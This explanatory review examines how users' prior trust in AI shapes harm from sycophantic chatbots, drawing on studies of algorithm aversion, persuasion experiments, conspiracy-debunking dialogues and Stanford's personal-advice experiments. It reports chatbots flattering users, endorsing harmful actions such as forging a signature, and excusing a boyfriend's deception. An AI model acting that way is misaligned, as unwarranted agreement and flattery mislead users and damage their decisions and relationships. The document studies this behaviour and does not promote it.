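# How differences in user trust change who is harmed by agreeable AI

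## Trust, reliance and the ways agreement can do harm

People use conversational AI programs (chatbots) such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up, to write, and to get advice on whether to take a job, what to do with savings, or who was in the wrong in an argument. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that ChatGPT alone has a billion users a week. The advice often favours what the user already thinks. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means that an AI agrees, praises or endorses when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Sycophancy does not require intention. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace it to training data and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy.

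Agreeable AI may mainly harm people who trust AI too much. If so, the remedy is to make those people more sceptical, or to find and protect them, and to leave everyone else alone. If not, sceptics need protection too, perhaps including protection from their own confidence that no chatbot could fool them. Testing this requires using the words "trust" and "harm" carefully, because each covers several different things.

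### What counts as sycophancy

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from Stanford University research in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply, on the discussion site Reddit, explained that the lack of bins was deliberate because visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o model praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

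A fact-checker would find little to correct in that answer. It is sycophantic because it endorses something the user did, which differs from agreeing with a false statement. In the plainest example of false agreement, from Du and colleagues, a user asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot confirms it. An answer key can settle such cases. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a model is sycophantic if it echoes a user's belief that 18 − 12 = 5, but is simply agreeing if the user correctly believes the answer is 6 and the model echoes that.

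The case of the rubbish on the tree has no answer key against which to check a chatbot's reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. This can occur even when the chatbot disagrees with what the user literally says. For example, if a person writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with that statement while affirming what they did.

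LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that separates "numerical" sycophancy, where the answer moves towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, the flattery and reassurance around it. Either can occur without the other. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, empathy and genuine agreement unless they come at the expense of independent judgment. An unflattering answer can also be sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts leaving out an awkward concern as sycophancy, as well as matching the user's certainty when the evidence supports less of it.

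Agreeable AI can harm people in several ways. A user may make a wrong decision, such as putting all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency because it doubled last month (an example from Du and colleagues). A relationship may suffer when a chatbot that has heard only one side agrees that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them (an example from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). A user may come to depend on the chatbot for reassurance. Agreement may also reinforce a delusion, a fixed false belief that friends or a doctor would have questioned. One conversation can be enough to lead to a bad investment or a needless break-up, while dependence and delusion are more likely to build up over many conversations.

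### Trust and reliance

From here on, trust means a person's belief that an AI is competent (performance trust) or honest and well-meaning (moral trust). Cheng and colleagues measure the two separately. This makes sense because someone may think a chatbot knows a lot about tax law but suspect that its maker built it to keep people talking. Prior trust is trust measured before the conversation under study, so the conversation cannot have caused it.

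Reliance is what a person does with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and points out that a person may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Some researchers define trust in terms closer to action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for instance, describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Treating trust as a belief makes it easier to notice when a person's behaviour does not match it.

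People can easily rely on a chatbot they don't trust. Suppose a father thinks chatbots make things up about medicine. At two in the morning his child has a rash, the pharmacy is closed, and he asks one anyway whether the cream in the cupboard will do. It says yes, and he puts the cream on, relying completely on a source he has little trust in. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports much the same pattern from interviews with students, who trusted human experts more but readily turned to AI because it was available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private.

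In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all four opening rounds, and the students saw the correct answer after each. On a fifth question, the assistant again argued against their first answer, and 61% ended up adopting its position, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching. Yet the same students afterwards rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Their experience did have some effect, since an assistant that had been right every time persuaded over 95%. Distrust seems to have protected students much better when they were confident in their own answers. The fifth question was one each student had felt least sure about, whereas in the fourth round, on questions they had felt confident about,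 students adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer in only 35% of disagreements.

People can also find AI advice convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing than a human adviser's (an average of 5.0 against 3.5), but neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices carried a real payoff. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

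### Two expectations about who suffers

One view is that agreeable AI does the most harm to people who trust it, because they accept its agreement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes more generally that people with high trust in AI will accept more of its incorrect recommendations, while people with low trust will reject more of its correct ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work for agreement. Ana and Beth have each quarrelled with a sister, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that she was right. Ana believes the chatbot judges fairly and would side with her 90% of the time if she were right but only 30% if she were wrong. If it sides with her, her odds of being right should triple from 3:2 to 9:2, or from 60% to about 82%. Beth believes the chatbot sides with everybody 90% of the time, right or wrong, so its agreement gives her no information and she stays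 at 60%. If people reason like this, Beth's distrust protects her completely, and a warning that brought Ana to Beth's opinion of chatbots would protect Ana too.

The rival expectation is that agreement needs little trust to influence users, because it confirms what they already want to believe. People need some trust in an adviser before they will change course, since that means giving something up, but agreement doesn't require them to give up anything. For example, Beth has half written an angry message to her sister and wants to send it. She knows the chatbot flatters people, but when it tells her that the message sounds reasonable, she sends it. She takes the reply as something like permission, not as evidence about who was right.

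Du and colleagues describe two mental shortcuts, one fitting each story. People may accept an answer because they see the AI as an authority (the authority heuristic) or because the answer fits what they already believe (the consistency heuristic). Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good human advice, doesn't show which of the two applies, since it mostly concerns advice that contradicts people. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites more relevant work, in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

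If the effect of sycophancy depends on trust, it should be small for people with low prior trust and grow as prior trust rises. If agreement works as permission, the effect should be about the same at every level of trust. How much trust matters may also depend on the kind of sycophancy, because a sceptic can look up the capital of Australia in a few seconds but cannot look up whether to apologise to her sister.

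### Counting the harm to a group

Both expectations concern what happens inside one conversation. The harm to a group depends on more than that:

total burden = amount of use × rate of unwarranted agreement × susceptibility × cost of the resulting error

Amount of use is the number of advice conversations in some period. The rate is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot agrees without good reason. Susceptibility is how far one sycophantic conversation shifts a person's judgment or plans. For calculations, it is simpler to treat susceptibility as the chance that such a conversation leads to an error. Severity is how much harm the error does.

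Public health researchers have long broken down unequal harm in a similar way. Gauffin (2026), in *Who is worthy of protection?*, reviews a model by the Swedish epidemiologist Finn Diderichsen and colleagues that separates unequal exposure to a hazard, unequal vulnerability to it and unequal consequences of falling ill. Policy could address any of the three. *Conceptualizing the Mechanisms of Social Determinants of Health* warns that exposure or susceptibility alone "incompletely explains" why some populations fare worse.

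In another example with invented numbers, people in one group trust AI and have 20 advice conversations a month, while people in a second group are wary and have 2. In both groups, the chatbot agrees without warrant in 10% of conversations, one in five of these sycophantic conversations leads to an error, and each error costs $50. The monthly burden per person is 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 × $50 = $20 in the first group and $2 in the second. The burden is ten times higher in the trusting group, even though trust doesn't change what happens within a conversation.

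Trust could instead affect susceptibility, or both susceptibility and use. If trusting users used the chatbot five times as much and were twice as susceptible, the gap would also be tenfold, and a survey that only counted harms would not show whether it came from use alone or from both. But the remedies differ. Teaching trusting users to be sceptical might help if they are more susceptible. If they only use the chatbot more, it would achieve nothing unless it also led them to use it less, while a less sycophantic model would lower the rate of harm for everyone and prevent the most harm among heavy users.

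Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published figures for the first two terms. Its automated classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. But relationships accounted for 12% of the roughly 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance, so around 1,100 conversations about relationships were sycophantic. That was more than for any other topic, and about a third of all sycophantic conversations. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when the user did not, so two people using the same chatbot may face different rates.

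The formula multiplies group averages, so it understates the burden if the heaviest users within a group are also the most easily swayed. Suppose half of the trusting group has 38 conversations a month and a susceptibility of 0.3, and the other half has 2 conversations and a susceptibility of 0.1. The averages are still 20 and 0.2, but the burden is 45% higher, at $29. Conlon and Schwardmann treat this as part of a problem they call selection, and test whether frequent users are more susceptible. The formula also leaves out benefits. A flattering answer may contain useful facts, and someone who asks for advice 20 times a month presumably gets some good advice.

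Sycophancy can itself raise trust, as Cheng and colleagues found, although *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which it lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly. If agreement raises trust and trust raises use, the harm to a group can grow from month to month with no change in the model. Trust measured after a conversation may also be a result of the sycophancy, so researchers can't use it to work out who was vulnerable beforehand.

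### Moderators, and what controlling for a trait leaves open

A moderator is a trait that changes the size of an effect. In *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, Pincus, Miles and colleagues (2011), who consulted a panel of 21 experts on clinical trials, distinguish moderators from predictors and mediators. A predictor is associated with a better or worse outcome whatever the treatment. A mediator changes during treatment and may help to explain how the treatment works. Prior trust could be a moderator or merely a predictor, while trust that rises during a conversation could be a mediator.

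Suppose an experiment randomly assigns people to a candid or a sycophantic chatbot, then asks them to rate from 1 to 7 how right they feel they were in a quarrel. Suppose also that people with low prior trust average 4.0 with the candid chatbot and 5.0 with the sycophantic one. If people with high prior trust average 4.5 with the candid chatbot and 5.5 with the sycophantic one, trust is only a predictor, because trusting people give higher ratings with either chatbot but sycophancy adds one point in both groups. If they average 4.5 and 6.5 instead, trust is a moderator, because sycophancy adds two points for people with high trust and one for people with low trust.

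An interaction test looks for that difference between differences. The researcher fits an equation such as

rating = a + b × sycophancy + c × trust + d × (sycophancy × trust)

where sycophancy is 1 for the sycophantic chatbot and 0 for the candid one, and trust is 1 for high and 0 for low. In the second set of averages a is 4.0, b is 1.0, c is 0.5 and d is 1.0. The test asks whether d differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

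Controlling for trust means fitting the equation without its last term. This allows trusting people to start higher but forces the effect of sycophancy to be the same for everyone. With two groups of equal size, the estimate would be 1.5 points, and the researcher could truthfully report that the effect remained after controlling for trust, even though it was twice as large in one group as in the other. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls effect modification (another name for moderation) "entirely different from confounding", the distortion that controlling for a trait is meant to remove. Its example of effect modification is an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men and raises it by half in women.

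The distinction affects how one reads the best-known study in the field, by Cheng and colleagues. Its summary states that the effects of sycophancy persisted when controlling for individual traits, including familiarity with AI. Whether trusting people are more susceptible is a separate question, and the article's interaction tests bear on it. In one of the three experiments, sycophancy did more to convince people that they were in the right if they had a positive attitude towards AI.

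Interaction tests need a lot of data. Splitting a sample in half doubles the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the effect estimated in each half. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference between the groups has four times the variance of the overall effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many people, which is the rule of thumb in Pincus and colleagues, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. An experiment just big enough to show that sycophancy sways people on average will usually be too small to show whether it sways trusting people more. If such an experiment finds no significant moderation by trust, either expectation could still be right.

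## Trust when a machine's advice contradicts the user

Psychologists were measuring trust in machine advice well before anyone used a chatbot, and in nearly all of their experiments the machine disagrees with the person. A participant makes an estimate, sees a different one from the machine and decides how much to revise their own. These experiments can show whether distrust makes people less willing to revise their estimates, and whether revising would have helped them. They show much less about what happens when the machine agrees, partly because the usual measure doesn't work in that case.

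### How the standard experiment works

In the usual design, called the judge-advisor system, a person makes a first estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

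Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an estimate of 140 and settles on 110. The advice was 40 away and the person moved 10, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. It would be 0 for someone who stayed at 100 and 1 for someone who switched to 140.

According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people move their estimates on average 30–35% of the way toward the advice they get, although someone with a single, randomly chosen adviser should generally move halfway, because the errors in two independent guesses partly cancel out. People tend to prefer their own estimates to anyone else's, so a low weight of advice needn't mean that someone distrusts the adviser. An experiment on trust in machines therefore needs a comparison group that gets equally good advice from humans.

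If the advice matches the person's first guess, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined, whatever the final answer. Advice close to the first guess can produce extreme values. If the first guess is 100, the advice is 101 and the final answer is 103, the formula gives 3, because the person moved three times as far as the advice suggested. Logg and colleagues, like earlier researchers, count anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. This limits the effect of extreme values on the average, but it also gives the same score to someone who moved to 101 and someone who moved to 103.

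A sycophantic chatbot mostly tells people that their first answer was right, and people who hear that will usually keep their answer. If the agreement has any effect, it probably makes them more confident, which can change what they do. A tenant who thinks there is a 60% chance that the landlord wrongly kept the deposit might write a polite letter. At 90%, the same tenant might go to court. The tenant's best guess is the same in both cases, so a measure of how far the guess moved would show no change.

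Some of these experiments measure confidence, but they don't isolate the effect of agreement. Logg and colleagues asked people how likely it was that their estimate of a stranger's weight was within 10 pounds of the truth. The average rose from 71% to 80% after advice labelled as an algorithm's and from 71% to 75% after advice labelled as other people's. Everyone saw the same number regardless of their guess, so these averages combine people whose guess the advice confirmed with people whose guess it contradicted.

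Jones and colleagues come closer. Their AI assistant argued for an answer chosen by the researchers, which in half of the opening rounds was the student's own. In one experiment, disagreement moved students' confidence 53 points towards the assistant's answer, while agreement was followed by a fall of 8 points. This is poor evidence that agreement has no effect. The researchers had picked questions on which students were already very confident (87% on average), which left little room for a rise. People who give an extreme rating also often give a milder one when asked again.

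### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

Two papers from before chatbots were widely used shaped this field, and at first they seem to contradict each other. The earlier one, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), gave algorithm aversion its name and reported five studies with nearly 2,400 participants in all. The algorithms were statistical models, formulas that turn a few facts into a prediction.

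In one study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. From information such as test scores and interview quality, they predicted how well real past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In a first stage with no bonus, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 predictions themselves, others did both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

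The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and human ones, and they were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though it had been more accurate for 83% of them.

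People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the admissions study, confidence in the model was 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen nothing and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to driving. A driver who loses twenty minutes by following a hunch thinks little of it, but many drivers would be reluctant to use a satnav again if it had suggested the same detour.

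Wounded pride doesn't fully explain the result. People who had watched the model perform were still less likely to choose it when the alternative was another participant's predictions, although they were more willing to choose it over a stranger's predictions than over their own.

The experiments behind the term "algorithm aversion" show people losing trust they had at first. They don't show the general dislike of machines that the term suggests, though later authors often cite them as if they did. People who had not seen the model make mistakes had more confidence in it than in human predictions, and Logg and colleagues point out that such people chose the model more often than the human.

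### Preferring advice with an algorithm's name on it

Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other people, a pattern they named algorithm appreciation. The advice was the average of many people's guesses, so either label was truthful, since an average is both the output of a simple algorithm and a summary of what people think. Because the number was the same under both labels, any difference in how people used it had to come from the label.

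In one experiment 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the advice "163 pounds" (the right answer was 164). Those who thought that an algorithm had produced the figure gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The effect size d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, was 0.42. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The result held up in quite different tasks:

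| Task | People compared | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a person's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment and offered a bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers wrongly expected advice labeled as human to have more influence.

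Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. In the experiment with the photograph, however, people who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm slightly more weight. Knowing about numbers may make an algorithm seem credible, while a professional reputation for forecasting may make people think even more highly of their own opinion. "Experienced users" therefore have different kinds of experience, and an expert's reluctance to take advice may reflect confidence in their own judgment more than distrust of the machine.

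Age made no visible difference to how much weight people gave the algorithm's advice about the photograph. Among the roughly 100 people who received that advice, the correlation was −0.05. The sample was too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.15 from zero, and because the median age was 28, it provides little evidence about people in their seventies.

The two papers' findings are compatible because their participants faced different choices. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, and no participants saw the algorithm fail. When they instead asked people to choose between the algorithm and their own estimate, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked participants to choose between a model and their own judgment, and aversion appeared after people had watched the model err. The subject of the advice may also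 matter. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to those from software.

So the same person could look averse to a machine's advice or appreciative of it, depending on the adviser it was compared with and what the person had just seen. This makes it hard to sort users permanently into trusting and wary groups. Both papers also concern machines that gave a number without reasons, whereas a chatbot can explain itself and answer objections fluently even when it is wrong.

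### Chatbots that argue for the wrong answer

Jones and colleagues tested whether people who have seen a chatbot make mistakes trust it less when it disagrees with them. As the previous section described, students who had just seen an assistant get four questions wrong still let it change their answer to a fifth about 61% of the time. Those students saw the right answer after every round, but the 128 students in a second experiment never saw it. In that experiment, the assistant's record made almost no difference. On the last question, students adopted its answer 90% of the time if it had been right in every earlier round and 89% of the time if it had been wrong in every one.

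The students had been unsure about these questions. The next experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder by ending on the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their average confidence was 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly chose which students would see the correct answers along the way.

Among students who saw the correct answers, 67% gave up their own correct answer when an assistant that had always been right contradicted them, compared with 21% when the assistant had always been wrong. Among students who did not see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

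Well-founded distrust cut the share of students misled from 67% to 21%. This is valuable evidence because the researchers assigned the assistant's record at random, so the groups differed only in what they had learned about the assistant. In a survey, people who distrust AI may also be more stubborn or better informed, and either trait could explain why they resist its advice.

But the students needed someone to tell them when the assistant was wrong. Without that, they often rejected its false arguments in the early rounds but trusted it just as much in the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. This makes it harder to hope that users will learn from experience, because people who ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or forgive a friend may not find out for years, if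 ever, whether the answer was good.

Jones and colleagues also found that students relied heavily on the assistant from the first round, and that this reliance fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. They had expected students to distrust it at first and trust it more as it proved itself. A fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The 263 people taking the advice were not told which kind they had, although 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first round, participants changed their answer 83% of the time if it was an AI and 50% of the time if it was human.

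All of these people saw the correct answers as they went along. By the final round, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90%, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. As in the earlier finding about statistical models, a machine's past errors counted for more than a person's. But an AI that was wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a human who had never been wrong. This comparison is less well controlled than the one in Logg and colleagues, because the advice itself differed. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and human advisers who had the right answer could not always explain it.

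Much of this comes from the assistant's arguments. In the experiment with 420 students, some received only a one-line message stating which answer was correct, which changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for a conversation. A fluent argument evidently persuades people beyond what their opinion of its source would account for, which helps explain how students could follow an assistant they rated as unreliable.

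Students who enjoyed effortful thinking gave way a little less often, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring this. Students who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no more resistant than the rest, even though they did better on the questions. The experiments did not measure how much each student trusted AI beforehand, so they can't show whether people who arrive with low trust behave like people who have just watched an assistant fail.

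An assistant can flatter users while contradicting them. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation. When the assistant's first message flattered the participant, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high as when it did not, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the conversations could explain this result. If flattery did have this effect, praise may make people more willing to accept that they are wrong, and a flattering assistant can do harm even while disagreeing with the user about the facts.

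### More trusted, but no more influential

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports an experiment in which people found AI advice convincing but did not act on it. Of the 572 participants, 150 were recruited as advisers. The others decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets, knowing that the winner's decision would be carried out with real money. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers told everyone truthfully whom they were talking to.

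People rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.4, a large difference (d = 0.92). But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The advice may still have had an effect. Calculations from the published figures show that the chatbot could have lowered donations by as much as £10, or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

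The transcripts suggest that the chatbot had so little effect, despite being so trusted, because it hardly ever contradicted anyone. It affirmed what the user was planning in 87% of conversations and challenged it in none, while human advisers affirmed the plan in 47% and challenged it in 3%. When the chatbot named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers put the decision directly to the same model 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. The researchers argue that it accommodated the user's point of view in conversation.

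The experiment had thus largely become a test of agreement, with little room for people to move toward the advice. Any effect was more likely to appear in their confidence. People's confidence in their decision averaged 82.7 after talking to the chatbot and 78.7 without advice. This fits the idea that agreement reassures people, but the difference could be chance. It was also no larger than the difference with human advisers (an average of 83.4), who affirmed people's plans much less often.

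Participants rated trustworthiness after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether people who already trusted AI were easier to sway. Their ratings may partly reflect how much the adviser agreed with them. People who saw their adviser as more sycophantic also tended to see it as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a chatbot or a person.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

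Testing whether prior trust matters requires measuring trust before an AI tries to change people's minds, in a sample large enough for an interaction test. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this for belief in conspiracy theories, where people usually benefit when the AI contradicts them.

Participants first rated how far they agreed with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed this into a single statement, such as that the moon landings were staged, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating of 50 or more. The AI then argued against the theory, addressing the specific evidence the participant had given, and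 the participant rated the statement again.

In the newer of two experiments, which included 903 people, average belief among those who had the full conversation fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Belief changed by 1.4 points in a control group, who talked to the AI about firefighters, American medicine or whether cats are better than dogs, so the full conversation lowered belief by about 13 points. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. A single message written for the person had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

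Does this work because people defer to a machine that they take to be neutral and clever? If so, one would expect people with little trust in AI to be almost unmoved. Costello and colleagues tested several explanations in an experiment with 1,290 people by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The ordinary version lowered belief by 10.9 points. These were the results when they changed it:

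| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

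Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference. Without them, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which had little effect. Most of the usual effect remained when people were told that the AI had an agenda, which should have made it look less neutral. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half the usual effect or more, so such a warning might still reduce the AI's influence somewhat. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI.

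To analyze trust, the researchers combined the newer experiment with two they had published in 2024. All three had asked participants the same question about trust before the conversation. Of the 2,594 participants, 1,697 had argued with the AI about their theory and 897 had talked about something else. Trust moderated the effect of the conversation, with each extra point of trust on the 7-point scale adding 2.13 points to the effect (plausible range 1.1 to 3.2).

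The conversation lowered belief by 14.1 points among people with average trust, 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above average (about 1.6 points on the trust scale), and 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below. People with low trust therefore got about three-quarters of the average benefit.

If one person disagrees that AI can be trusted (a 2 on the scale) and another agrees (a 6), they are four points apart, so the expected difference in how far the AI moves them is 4 × 2.13, or about 8.5 points on the 100-point scale of belief. Average trust in the newer experiment was about 4.3. If the relationship is a straight line through that average, the wary person's belief would fall by about 9 points and the trusting person's by nearly 18. Costello and colleagues describe the contribution of trust as modest, and it usually is from one person to the next, but it roughly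 doubles the effect between people with opposite attitudes to AI.

The size of this moderation is less certain than its direction. The researchers had not planned the analysis before collecting the data. In the newest experiment alone, which compared 539 people, each point of trust added only 1.17 points, and that could have been chance. The two older experiments gave 3.01 and 2.01. These estimates don't differ by more than one would expect from sampling, and the newest experiment was too small to reliably detect a figure below about 2.7. This shows why interaction tests need so many people. The newest experiment clearly showed that the AI changed people's minds, but it took nearly five times as many people to find that trust made a difference.

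The researchers also did not assign trust at random, and people who distrust AI may differ from others in ways that would make them slower to change their minds about anything. In one of the older experiments, people who said they revised their beliefs in response to evidence changed their views more than others did, although they answered those questions after the conversation. So persuading someone to trust AI more might not make them more open to correction by the amount the formula gives. The work of Jones and colleagues is better evidence that trust itself has an effect, because chance determined the assistant's record.

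People's explanations are consistent with a limited role for trust. Those who had changed their minds mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and few mentioned its trustworthiness. Among those who had not, some complained of thin evidence and others said the AI was biased. A sceptic can check an argument without trusting the person or machine that makes it. For example, someone who hears that the flag on the moon was held out by a rod along its top edge has a reason to drop one piece of evidence for a hoax, and that reason is equally good whether it comes from a chatbot or a friend.

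### What distrust costs when the machine is right

Some of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments kept a correct answer because they distrusted the AI. In the conspiracy dialogues, the people with the least trust kept more of a belief that was probably false. In both cases, wary people changed their minds less when an AI contradicted them, which helped them only when the AI was wrong.

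In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot contradicts each of two users 100 times and is right 80 times. Each user is equally likely to accept its advice whether it is right or wrong. The trusting user accepts 70% of the advice, which gives 56 useful corrections and 14 new mistakes. The wary user accepts 50%, which gives 40 useful corrections and 10 new mistakes. The wary user therefore makes 4 fewer mistakes but misses 16 more corrections. If the chatbot were right only 20 times, the wary user would make 16 fewer mistakes and miss 4 more corrections.

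The example assumes that wary people reject good and bad advice alike. Whether they can tell the two apart seems to depend on what they already know. Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% sure of their answer, a chatbot arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them than one arguing for a falsehood. When people were 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point. People mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, and a general suspicion of chatbots will then lead them to reject good advice as readily as bad.

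People with low trust therefore benefit less when an AI contradicts them, though the conspiracy dialogues suggest the loss is not very large, since even wary people changed their minds a good deal. The dialogues did not test whether low trust also protects people from flattery, because the AI never endorsed a participant's conspiracy theory, and the control group, who talked about cats and dogs, heard no opinion on theirs. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same question about trust and then randomly assign some people to a chatbot that agrees with them.

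## Advice on personal conflicts: the Stanford experiments

Cheng and colleagues came close to running that test. In three experiments, they randomly assigned people to an AI that took their side in a personal conflict or to one that told them they were wrong. They also asked participants how they felt about AI in general, but only at the end, when the AI's reply could already have changed their answers.

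Cheng began the work after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft break-up texts, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Her team first checked how often chatbots take the user's side.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The team gave 11 language models three sets of messages. The first set was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers who took a clear position on these endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models endorsed it about 87% of the time on average, 48 percentage points more often. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team picked only posts where forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set described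 harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

News reports often repeat the finding that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans. This figure is also a difference in percentage points, and on ordinary requests for advice the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did.

The models rarely said outright that the user was right. One user asked if he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions were "unconventional" but came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution".

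These rates leave out replies that took no clear position, which made up more than half of every model's replies to ordinary requests for advice and 69% of the human ones. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since released newer ones. In the appendix to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that endorsement of harmful actions varied widely between models, from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Two equally trusting people could therefore meet very different amounts of sycophancy if they used different apps.

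### What the three experiments found

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had defended. In one dilemma, a man announced his wife's pregnancy to his family at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised the person, and wrote a message to the other party. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, making amends or changing their behaviour.

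In the tone experiment (study 2a), half of the replies sounded like a warm friend and half like a neutral machine. In the label experiment (study 2b), all the replies were neutral in tone, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had.

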